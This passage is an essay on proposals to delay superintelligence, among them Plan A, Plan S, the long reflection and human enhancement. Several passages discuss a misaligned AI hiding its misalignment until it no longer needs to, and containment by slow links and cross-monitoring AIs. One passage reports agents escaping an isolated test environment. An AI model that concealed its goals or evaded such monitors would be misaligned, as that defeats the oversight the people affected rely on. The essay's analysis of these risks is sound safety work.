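In the scenario, the US government realises in the late 2020s that it cannot control an approaching intelligence explosion while it is racing China, and it proposes a deal. China accepts, partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. Larsen's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo set out four principles for the deal in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published:

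- Buy time. AI research continues at a more ordinary pace, with no intelligence explosion.
- Make research public. Companies publish how they train their models and what values they put into them, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Spread AI widely. Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the best systems.
- Keep the progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise a new race would start with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as the old one.

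The countries would not need to trust each other. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how compliance would be checked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Governments would trace existing chips through sales records and the power consumption of large data centres, then move them to licensed sites that both sides could inspect. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of the chips. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks it would take only one or two years to develop.

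Each stage of the decade has its own purpose:

- **Late 2020s.** The US and China make the deal and bring their chips under inspection.
- **Early 2030s.** Companies train stronger models below a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise together. People everywhere can use the results.
- **About 2035.** Companies stop at AI that matches top human experts at almost all tasks.
- **2035 to 2040.** Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, while people debate what values a more powerful AI should have. By 2038, alignment is an established science.
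- **2040.** Governments give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Humans still make ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards.

The stop in 2035 is the most important part of the plan. Alexander describes the expert-level AIs working for about ten years, though the scenario's dates allow only about five. The date of 2040 is less firm than the title suggests. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander says the explosion begins soon after the handover mainly to keep the story moving, and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100, people should give them that long.

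Kokotajlo argues that a few months would not be enough. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so testing would not reveal every failure. Developers would probably change their methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to abandon a training run and start again. Safety measures also take time. He thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could finish in a few years.

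This plan depends on getting honest work from AIs before anyone has solved alignment, and it relies on containment until then. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to humans. Researchers would use the first generation to make its successors more trustworthy, then give those successors more of the work. The method could succeed, but an undetected early mistake could spoil all the work that builds on it.

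Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time. The project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if they do, he estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

The deal may come too late. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2028. Lifland and Halstead, two of his co-authors on Plan A, have since joined a forecast that an AI able to do this will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, a president who proposed the deal in 2029 would be trying to stop an intelligence explosion that had already started.

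### A slowdown in which the economy nearly doubles every year

The Plan A scenario delays superintelligence, but almost everything else in it speeds up. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario the economy grows about 85% a year by 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. According to a footnote in the scenario, the AI Futures Project expects world output and average real wealth to rise roughly 200-fold during the 2030s.

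This growth would happen despite strict limits. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the scenario at length, describes a cap that lets each country's production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the US is allowed 80 million robots, and permits for more cost around $200,000 each. AI-run industry must stay in special zones that other countries can monitor. The reviewer expects permits to cost more and growth to be slower, at perhaps 30–60% a year. The reviewer also thinks the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the US would object to a limit based on how many each country already had.

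Governments would support people without jobs through a "citizen's dividend", which Astral Codex Ten puts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. The numbers are hard to take literally, but the dividend would solve Moravec's problem of factories whose customers have no wages. It would also help people keep their standing when nobody needed their labour.

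Growth this fast is a serious problem, though, if the aim is to give societies time to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technology raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the last century, which compounds to roughly a 2.7-fold rise. A 200-fold rise in one decade would disrupt people's lives far more than a century of ordinary progress. Parliaments would have to deal with the end of most paid work, new political movements and the status of digital minds within a few years. Plan A gives alignment research much more time than it gives voters and lawmakers.

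Kokotajlo accepts that the period would be bewildering. He expects social change to lag well behind technology because humans would still think at their normal speed, but he also expects AI assistants to help them keep up. Alexander hopes that trustworthy AI forecasters would help voters and politicians see where each policy leads. This may be the best available answer, but it is awkward that by 2040 people would be relying on AI advice to decide whether to give AI the final say over their weapons. Whether that meets the consent standard of peace depends on how well people could check the advice for themselves.

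There is also an argument for allowing the growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that richer societies tend to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars, since people with more to lose take fewer risks. On this view, societies should collect as much of the wealth as possible before the most dangerous step. A generous dividend would also give voters a reason to keep supporting the deal, which a plain ban would not.

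### Could research outrun the deal?

One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that limits on large computing clusters would leave researchers free to look for better algorithms. If somebody published a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, inspecting big data centres would achieve nothing. The reader wanted governments to restrict publication of AI research, much as the US restricts what experts may publish about nuclear weapons.

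Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms. Regulators would decide which new methods companies may use, and compulsory publication would make discoveries less profitable, since competitors could copy them. A member of the project, replying on its behalf, said that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if politicians would support them. Another participant noted that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept the results secret from everybody else, both governments would know about a very efficient algorithm, and either could run it without the other finding out.

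Publication alone probably can't produce much of the slowdown. Another reader reported that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's co-authors, had conceded this on a podcast and said most of the effect would have to come from regulation.

It is doubtful that regulators could do this well. One critic in the same discussion imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper about making its chatbot smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, several companies have copied the method. The critic expects rules like these to slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and would prefer governments to control chips, factories and chip-making machines, which are physical objects they can count.

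This criticism is persuasive because evaluating a new idea requires more judgement than counting machines, which mostly requires access to them. In partial defence, one participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, controlling chips would also slow most algorithmic research. But Plan A lets computing power grow very quickly during the deal, so a breakthrough that regulators missed would have far more hardware to run on.

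Another objection is that millions of AIs as capable as the best human experts would inevitably produce superintelligence. One critic expects this within a few years of the plan's start, and thinks people would lose control of so many brilliant minds whatever rules they had written.

The project's members replied by asking who would build it. Legal AI research would be open to inspection, and monitors would notice if anyone used the expert-level AIs for unauthorised research. An illegal project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. They give such a project around a 10% chance of secretly reaching even expert-level AI before 2040. They worry more about politics, and see about a 50% chance that the deal will have collapsed or badly weakened by then.

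Their reply deals well with secret human projects but less well with the AIs themselves. In Plan A, AIs do most office work and direct millions of robots, so they would have great influence outside their guarded data centres without escaping. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their supposedly isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Plan A would use much stronger security, with several independent sets of monitors, but it would have to contain far more capable systems for years.

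Plan A also assumes that a frightened government would leave superintelligence in private hands. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned this, noting that voters dislike AI companies and the US has nationalised businesses before. Nationalisation might make a deal with China easier to enforce, but it would also put the best systems under one government's control, which Plan A is supposed to prevent.

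### Why not take longer?

The scenario also describes an alternative, Plan S, a nearly complete shutdown with no set end. Under it, major countries ban AI research, and computer scientists come to regard it much as biologists regard human cloning. AI progress slows by at least a factor of ten. The project's members say Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

They chose Plan A mainly because they don't expect any agreement to last. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples from nuclear arms control. The START treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, while the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If a deal fails after fifty years in which nobody has made much progress on alignment, people will face the same problem they started with.

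Alexander gives other reasons for not waiting too long. Hidden chips could eventually train something dangerous, although the project estimates that this would take more than a decade. Better hardware might one day let a university laboratory do what now requires a giant data centre, and then nobody could verify a ban. A longer wait would also leave people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent. Given these risks, he thinks a delay could last decades, but not centuries.

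Some supporters of Plan S would also dismantle the chip industry, which would make a restarted race much slower. One of them, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, expects the world to improve during a long pause even if nobody has a plan for the time. Europe has become far more peaceful and democratic since 1926, and the US and China might be as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are today.

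This is the most optimistic version of the argument that delay gives societies time, but the example is not entirely reassuring, because the hundred years in which France and Germany became friends included the Second World War. Long-term trends may well be good, but a society that waited for them would still have to survive whatever happened in the meantime.

The choice between the plans depends partly on who would do the preparing. Plan A would use expert-level AIs to do an enormous amount of research in a few years, at the risk of losing control of them. Plan S avoids that risk, but humans would have to do nearly all the work, and Kokotajlo thinks even a decade of human research would probably not solve alignment. Plan S therefore needs either many decades or better human researchers, which is why some of its supporters propose human enhancement.

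*Plan A by AI 2040* also doubts that a taboo could slow research tenfold. The reviewer expects that a ban would require intrusive surveillance, because the line between ordinary computer science and forbidden AI research is much less clear than the line around human cloning. More capable AI could help governments enforce the ban, but governments that waited for that help might start too late.

### An extra year or two

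Other people want much less time. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for "an extra year or two". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter also asks for a shorter slowdown than Plan A.

Even a delay of a year or two could make a big difference if the transition is very short. If the critical period would otherwise last one year, as Larsen fears, the extra time would double or triple it. Companies could investigate worrying behaviour before training the next model, and outside evaluators would have time to report their findings. Governments could appoint and train staff, or pass a law they had already drafted.

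Amodei's delay would probably not be long enough to create a lasting international institution. Intelsat's members took nine years to get from interim agreements to permanent ones, even though they only had to agree about communications satellites. Kokotajlo also thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. If he is right, the delay would end before anyone had solved it.

Still, a short slowdown could be a step towards a longer one. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress, he expects slowing the US would slow China too. One measure he supports would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. That rule would also limit the experiments that may be driving Anthropic's acceleration, which a cap on final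 training runs would not.

The value of a short delay also depends on when it comes. A year's pause in 2026 would give human researchers another year with today's models. The same pause might produce far more alignment work if it came once AI could do expert-level research, provided the AIs were trustworthy enough to use. But waiting is risky, since AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. The best time to pause may last only a few months, and outsiders might not recognise it until it had passed.

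## Waiting until wiser people can decide

Plan A and Plan S both use a delay to get work done. Another argument for delay is that it could change who decides about posthuman minds. Some philosophers want humanity to think for centuries first. Others would start by making a few people much cleverer, while a third group thinks this is dangerous unless people also become more moral.

### The long reflection

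In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a strategy for humanity in three stages:

1. Existential security: people reduce the risk of extinction, and of other disasters that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, to a low level and keep it there.
2. The long reflection: people work out what kind of future they want.
3. Achieving our potential: they build it.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes Ord at length in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* before attacking his proposal. In the quoted passages, Ord argues that trial and error, people's usual way of managing risk, doesn't work for a mistake that nobody survives. He thinks people would need to be fairly confident about the broad shape of their aims before each step that could fix much of the future in place, though they wouldn't need to settle every moral question first. One of his examples of such a step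 is giving people the freedom to adopt many new biological forms, so creating posthuman minds would clearly count as one too.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) excerpts two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill described a similar period. He points out that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and taking ethics very seriously, and he expects that people today are making errors just as bad. In one interview he imagines 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and in the other he suggests a million years. If civilisation lasts for another billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of that time as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

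Before the reflection began, people would cut extinction risk almost to zero and, ideally, end poverty. MacAskill would also welcome changes that seem good on almost any moral view, including higher intelligence, more empathy and better knowledge of the world. People would leave open whether to settle space, which moral theory is correct and even how to find that out. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it. The AIs could supply arguments, but humans would make the judgements, or hand them over very gradually.

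The reflection might end in a compromise, with one part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing and another pursuing pure bliss. MacAskill also considers giving each of ten billion people about a thousand galaxies and letting them trade. He thinks this would turn out fairly well, but many people might miss the right moral answer, if there is one. He hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that moral questions have correct answers.

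### Before or after superintelligence?

The long reflection is a reason to delay superintelligence only if the reflection should come first, and its supporters have not been clear about whether it should. In 2018 MacAskill described a society with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now" and AIs that can do moral philosophy, which sounds as though much of the transition has already happened.

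In July 2026, in a discussion of Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said that he had meant the long reflection to come before superintelligence and thought MacAskill had too. In an ideally managed world, he said, people would avoid the risk of building superintelligence and develop narrower tools to help them think, like Wikipedia or software that proves theorems. He would ideally give the reflection thousands of years, with an upper limit of millions, after which humanity would start to lose an appreciable fraction of its future.

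MacAskill's recent work suggests that a shorter delay could be enough. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The essay is mainly about what should come after superintelligence. If a viatopia can follow superintelligence, people need to delay superintelligence only until they can reach it safely, which might take years. Ord's version of the long reflection needs a delay at least a hundred times as long as Plan A's, with a treaty that holds AI back throughout.

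### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks a society that tried to avoid irreversible change for centuries would have to control nearly everything. Many small choices that push in the same direction can add up, within a few decades, to a change that is extremely hard to undo. For example, a country that has gradually rebuilt its towns around the car can't easily go back, even though nobody made a single decision to rebuild them. Preventing changes like this would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Ord hopes to manage with the bare minimum of binding international rules, because he fears that a world run as one country could become totalitarian. Hanson replies that coordination on the scale the plan requires would amount to "world government".

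He also doubts that the reflection would ever end. People who grew up in a static world of debate would see it as proper, or even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to move on. The society would then have entrenched the attitudes of its time, which is the mistake the reflection was meant to prevent. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critique that Hanson draws on, asks why people who could sustain a 10,000-year philosophy project would ever want to stop.

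Ord calls this a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technologies and choices until the reflection is over. They would hold back only radical steps, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion, one participant similarly suggested forbidding only changes that people could not reverse even in principle. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that if we allow the cost to be high enough, perhaps only total extinction is irreversible.

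Ord's narrower ban avoids much of the objection about world government, since policing a few forbidden projects is much easier than policing all social change. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But the gradual changes he describes would continue under a narrow ban. A society could keep its promise not to build superintelligence and still drift over a few centuries into a state where nobody was free to choose differently.

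Ending the reflection is also a problem. Ord is wary of a formal structure because it might trap people, and because philosophy made progress over the last three thousand years without one. That is reasonable, but without any structure it is hard to see who could declare the reflection finished. Another participant in the discussion argued that a long reflection is feasible because most human societies have been far more static than ours. This makes a long halt look easier to sustain, but it also makes Hanson's fear of an endless one more plausible.

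Part of the dispute is about values. Several participants thought even endless reflection would be better than the world of copied minds in *The Age of Em*. In replies that appear to be his, Hanson says he would prefer that world, which he thinks probably contains more of what he values than ours does.

### Would more time make people wiser?

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the long reflection MacAskill describes in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, argues that the reflection could make people worse at thinking. War and commerce punish those who misunderstand the world. Without such pressures, the essay predicts, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or helped people demand resources. If economic growth also stopped, people could get richer only at each other's expense, and they would use moral arguments as weapons.

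The essay's main historical example is Japan, which the author says made no great advance during its centuries of near-isolation. This is a weak example, since Japanese literacy and commerce grew considerably in that period. The essay also concedes that MacAskill doesn't clearly forbid growth, and under Ord's version, trade and science would continue. Its criticism of one of MacAskill's safeguards is stronger. He suggests using migration as evidence of which societies are better to live in, but also that laws might stop any country from becoming too populous. The most attractive countries might then have to turn people away, and migration would no longer be good evidence.

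Dai argues in his essay that humans are too flawed to build or oversee very powerful AI, and that more time to think won't fix this by itself. He says people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it. They also care a lot about status but rarely discuss it when planning to do good, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. He proposes a "long self-correction", also to be completed before superintelligence. He thinks people have, somewhat mysteriously, made progress on such flaws over a very long time, and he hopes this may continue if nobody gains the power to stop it.

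Ord agrees with most of this and regards the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but he and Dai disagree about when humanity would be safe. Ord thinks humanity should become secure first and then reflect. Dai thinks people can't be secure until they have corrected most of their flaws, because before then they might adopt a bad ideology or end the reflection early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. There is little evidence for either view, because there is only one human history to learn from, and it includes both the abolition of slavery and the invention of totalitarianism.

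Thinking may also be a poor substitute for experience. One commenter on Dai's essay describes a teenager who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years and finds in her first month of work that she hates it. A society could make the same mistake about a future it had only imagined. The commenter suggests moving forward in small steps and deliberating after each, but this is hard with superintelligence if the first step can't be undone.

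The philosopher Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA excerpts, points out a limit to all arguments for leaving decisions to wiser successors. If careful and compassionate people end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures. The worst outcomes are more likely to come from things going wrong before such people have any say. A delay therefore has to help wise people gain power as well as give them more time.

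### Making some people much cleverer first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want governments to halt AI development and suggest using the time to make some humans much more intelligent so that they could work on alignment.

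They don't want the halt to last forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

The proposal follows from Yudkowsky and Soares's view of alignment. If the first misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, researchers can't learn from the failure, so they have to recognise a bad plan before they try it. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers aren't good enough at this, but enhanced humans might be. Enhanced humans would also start with human motives, which nobody knows how to give reliably to an AI.

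In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether cognitive enhancement should come sooner. The worry is that cleverer people would build AI sooner too. To assess it, he distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, lasts as long as the world remains vulnerable to it, so waiting twice as long roughly doubles the chance of being hit. A step risk comes from making a particular transition, and its size depends mostly on how well prepared people are when they make it.

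Bostrom treats superintelligence mainly as a step risk, one that comes from the transition itself, so he cares more about being better prepared than about when it arrives. He expects greater human intelligence to help more with alignment than with AI development, which relies more on experiments and faster hardware. Alignment requires foresight because people may not get a second try. He therefore leans towards enhancing human intelligence earlier, even if that brings superintelligence closer. *Superintelligence 27* adds that emulations smarter than humans could bring some of the same benefits if they came before AI.

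When Bostrom wrote this in 2014, human enhancement and AI both seemed decades away. AI that can automate AI research might now arrive in 2027, so enhancement can come first only if governments stop AI development for a long time.

### How much enhancement, and how soon?

Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much choosing among embryos could raise a child's expected IQ. They assumed that the usable genetic differences between a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The expected gain from choosing the best of n embryos is then 7.5 × E(n), where E(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The gain is about 4 points for the best of two embryos, about 11.5 for the best of ten, and about 19 for the best of a hundred.

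These are upper limits, because they assume that genetic tests predict perfectly. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the tests available then would gain only about 2.5 points.

Some supporters of enhancement hope for a gain of three standard deviations of the general population, or 45 points. To get this from one round of selection, parents would need an embryo six of the smaller standard deviations above their own average, which is about one embryo in a billion. A gain this large would instead require extensive gene editing or several generations of selection in a laboratory.

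Enhancing adults would be quicker, but it looks harder. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a researcher who had co-written a proposal to edit adults' genes said it now seemed far too optimistic and would need big breakthroughs in gene editing and delivery to the brain. Another participant noted that childhood shapes the brain in ways that later editing may not undo. The researcher thinks genetic engineering of embryos is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. The children would then have to grow up, so the first greatly enhanced researchers might start work in the 2060s.

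### Would enhanced people wait?

A reader asked in the same discussion why Plan S, the AI Futures Project's near-total shutdown, doesn't include human enhancement. Kokotajlo replied that he thinks enhancement is less important than its supporters believe. Better public reasoning or widely available lie detectors could also leave the world better prepared for superintelligence. He worried that "superbabies" might race to build superintelligence and get there faster because they were smarter. He also worried that brain implants might drive some users slightly insane, and that a million people could be using the unsafe versions while scientists worked on better ones.

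The reader answered that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the few who raced. The reader added that, as far as anyone knows, we could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. People shouldn't make important, irreversible decisions while drunk or tired, and present humans may be similarly impaired compared with what they could become.

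Kokotajlo had assumed that only a small group would be enhanced. He thought it almost impossible to raise everyone by three standard deviations in less than 30 years, and very unlikely even in 60. Most people would have to accept a practice they now find abhorrent, and he expected that to happen only after the first enhanced children had become adults.

Simple arithmetic supports him. About 130 million children are born each year, so even if every child born from now on were enhanced, it would take nearly 50 years for them to make up half of the world's adults.

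Kokotajlo also observed that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI have very high IQs, so intelligence seems to correlate with joining the AI race. This evidence is weaker than it looks because AI companies select for intelligence when they hire, as do the universities and institutes where many of their critics work. Raising someone's IQ might not make them any keener to build superintelligence. But the example shows that being very clever doesn't stop people from joining a race they consider dangerous. Enhancing a few alignment researchers could still be worthwhile, provided the halt continued while they worked and they could not end it on their own.

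### Making people more moral first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think this order could be disastrous. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), they argue that causing great harm is generally easier than doing an equal amount of good, and that scientific progress keeps giving more people greater destructive power. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress, so they see a reason to oppose such enhancement unless extensive moral enhancement accompanies it.

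The number of people who could cause a catastrophe matters more than the average person's character. Suppose that each person able to make a devastating pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance of using it each year. If n people have the ability, the yearly chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. With the same chance per person, this is 0.1% for a thousand people and 63% for a million.

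In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu explain why they think ordinary morality is inadequate. Humans evolved in small groups with simple technology. We care most about people close to us and about the near future, and a thousand deaths don't move us a thousand times as much as one. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they think have a partly biological basis. They support moral education but doubt that it will work quickly enough.

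The 2008 paper suggests that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. Compulsory enhancement could prevent mass death, but it would not meet the standard of consent that a peaceful transition requires.

John Harris, also a philosopher, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He values what he calls, after Milton, the "freedom to fall". If a treatment made it impossible for people to do wrong, they would no longer deserve credit for doing right. He also denies that morality consists mainly of having the right feelings. Racism, for example, depends partly on false beliefs, which education and clearer thinking can correct. Harris therefore considers cognitive enhancement one of the best forms of moral enhancement and thinks people will need more science to survive future dangers.

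Persson and Savulescu answer that a person who finds cruelty repugnant is no less free than one who finds it tempting. This seems right for a treatment that strengthens sympathy and lets people make up their own minds. Harris's objection is much stronger against a treatment that blocks certain choices. His claim about reasoning covers only some wrongdoing, because better information may cure a prejudice but may also help an intelligent fanatic build a better weapon.

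### Can anyone make people more moral?

*Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (Kosfeld et al., 2005) reported that 45% of volunteers given a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin handed over the maximum amount in an investment game with strangers, compared with 21% of those given a placebo. But the study had only 58 investors, and *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck et al., 2020) found no overall effect among 677 people. More trust might not be an improvement anyway. *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* (De Dreu et al., 2011) reported that the hormone made Dutch men favour their own group.

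In *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. This change would be progress under some moral theories and decline under others, so the experiment could not show whether the drug had made anyone more moral.

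The best evidence that drugs can improve conduct concerns self-control. In *Medication for Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality* (2012), Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues studied more than 25,000 Swedes with the disorder and found that men's crime rates were 32% lower during periods when they took medication. They compared the same people at different times, which rules out many other explanations, though not all. But a terrorist with better self-control might be more dangerous. Persson and Savulescu accepted in 2008 that effective moral enhancement was probably distant, and nothing since has brought it much closer.

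### Where the three proposals conflict

Ord lists genetically improving human biology among the decisions that should wait for enough reflection. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to start something like it during the halt. Both sides might accept a few hundred enhanced volunteers, since that would not commit the whole species, but they would not both accept a programme for everyone. MacAskill is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares here. He said in 2018 that higher IQ, all else equal, "just seems strictly good", which Persson and Savulescu explicitly deny.

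Dai's position is also a problem for supporters of cognitive enhancement. He chose to focus on human flaws that seem hard to fix even with higher intelligence. If he is right, enhanced researchers could solve alignment and still be unfit to decide what to do with a superintelligence.

Moral enhancement conflicts with the long reflection in a less obvious way, because it requires people to decide first which traits are improvements, and the reflection is supposed to leave such questions open. Most people would agree on reducing cruelty, but not on how far parents should favour their own children over strangers. If a government weakened that preference throughout a generation, those people might later endorse the change because of the treatment rather than because it was right.

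The proposals also distribute power differently. Everyone is supposed to take part in the long reflection, though a small minority might do most of the thinking, as in the Renaissance. Cognitive enhancement would create an elite whose reasoning other people might not be able to check. Compulsory moral enhancement would give great power to whoever chose the treatment, who would not yet have received it.

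Of the three, enhancing a small number of researchers fits best within a delay that governments might conceivably maintain, though even this would probably take about 40 years. It would help most if a shortage of talent is limiting progress on alignment. It would help much less with Ord's or Dai's concern that humanity as a whole doesn't yet know what it should want.

### The reversal test

The reader who debated enhancement with Kokotajlo appealed to a test that Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed in *The Reversal Test*. The test is meant to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity, such as human intelligence, would be bad and that reducing it would also be bad, they should explain why the present level is better than any nearby level. If they can't, we have some reason to suspect bias.

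Bostrom and Ord also give a double version of their reversal test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, so people take a permanent genetic treatment that exactly cancels the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Few people would want to put poison back in the water to prevent this. Anyone who would let it happen but opposes enhancement today needs to explain the difference.

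Persson and Savulescu could reasonably argue that making people either less or more intelligent could be harmful, because less intelligent people would still have nuclear weapons and dangerous knowledge but would be worse at managing them, while more intelligent people would invent new weapons sooner.

The same test applies to the date when superintelligence arrives. Someone who opposes both an earlier and a later arrival must explain why the present schedule is best. That schedule depends on things like chip prices, investors' confidence and rivalry between companies. Nobody chose it for its safety, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were ideal.

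One respectable answer is that a later date would be better, but the means of achieving it, such as intrusive inspections, would do more harm than the delay would do good. We can use a version of the double test to check whether this is someone's real reason for opposing delay. Suppose researchers discovered that superintelligence needed much more computing power than they had thought, and would therefore arrive five years later without any treaty or ban. An opponent of delay who welcomed this news would be objecting to the means, while one who wanted an emergency programme to restore the original date would believe that sooner is better.

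Supporters of delay also have to explain why, if ten extra years would help, twenty would not help more. Alexander answers that agreements decay and hidden projects catch up, so he would accept a delay of decades but not centuries. Ord, who hopes for thousands of years, has to assume a world secure enough for agreements to last that long.

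## Indefinite halts and how they would be enforced

People who want no transition to posthuman minds, or none in the foreseeable future, have to explain how anyone could sustain an indefinite halt, though they don't have to justify a particular length of delay.

### Giving up dangerous knowledge

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for relinquishment in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might be able to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or a self-copying machine could spread around the world from a single release. Building a nuclear weapon also takes rare materials and large plants that governments can watch. Joy expected the newer technologies to require little more than knowledge and ordinary equipment, so that a small group,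 or even one person, could eventually cause a catastrophe. He saw limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge as the only realistic response.

Persson and Savulescu later shared Joy's worry about how many people could do great harm. They wanted to improve people, while Joy wanted to prevent anyone from having the means to do such harm. His approach has the advantage of not requiring anyone to predict who will become dangerous.

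Joy's main precedent was the renunciation of biological weapons. The US gave up its own in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and an international treaty followed in 1972. He thought relinquishment would need similar commitments, verified on a much larger scale, and he wanted scientists and engineers to take something like a doctor's oath. The precedent supports him only partly. The 1972 treaty bans weapons but leaves biologists free to study germs, whereas Joy would have had to restrict the research itself. The treaty also has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

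### Defending human nature

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried more about changing people than about building machines. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that equal rights depend on something all humans share, which he calls Factor X. It is the whole that reason, language and emotion form together, rather than any one of them alone. He thinks it rests on human nature, which he defines as the traits typical of our species that come from our genes. If rich parents could buy better genes for their children, the old claim that some people are born to rule might come true, and belief in equal rights might not survive.

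Fukuyama also doubts that anyone can improve one trait without changing others. In his 2004 essay *Transhumanism*, he says that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. This is a good reason for caution, because people might find out what they had lost only after the change, if at all.

He would ban reproductive cloning but not biotechnology as a whole, and would have regulators allow treatments for disease while restricting enhancement. A critic could reply that laws and habits already protect people's equal rights despite their very unequal abilities. But it is much less certain that laws could do this if some people's abilities were as far above everyone else's as a posthuman mind's would be.

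A society that followed only his advice would do little to hold back AI, since machines could surpass humans without any change to human genes. It could keep human nature intact and still lose control of its future. It would also lack the enhanced researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

### Closing the gates but keeping the tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to "close the Gates" to AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He would still allow AI that lacks at least one of these properties, such as a self-driving car, which acts on its own but has a narrow job, or an "oracle" that could answer hard questions on any subject but would take no actions. Aguirre thinks such "Tool AI" could provide nearly everything people want from AI, including faster medical research, while humans still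 make the important decisions.

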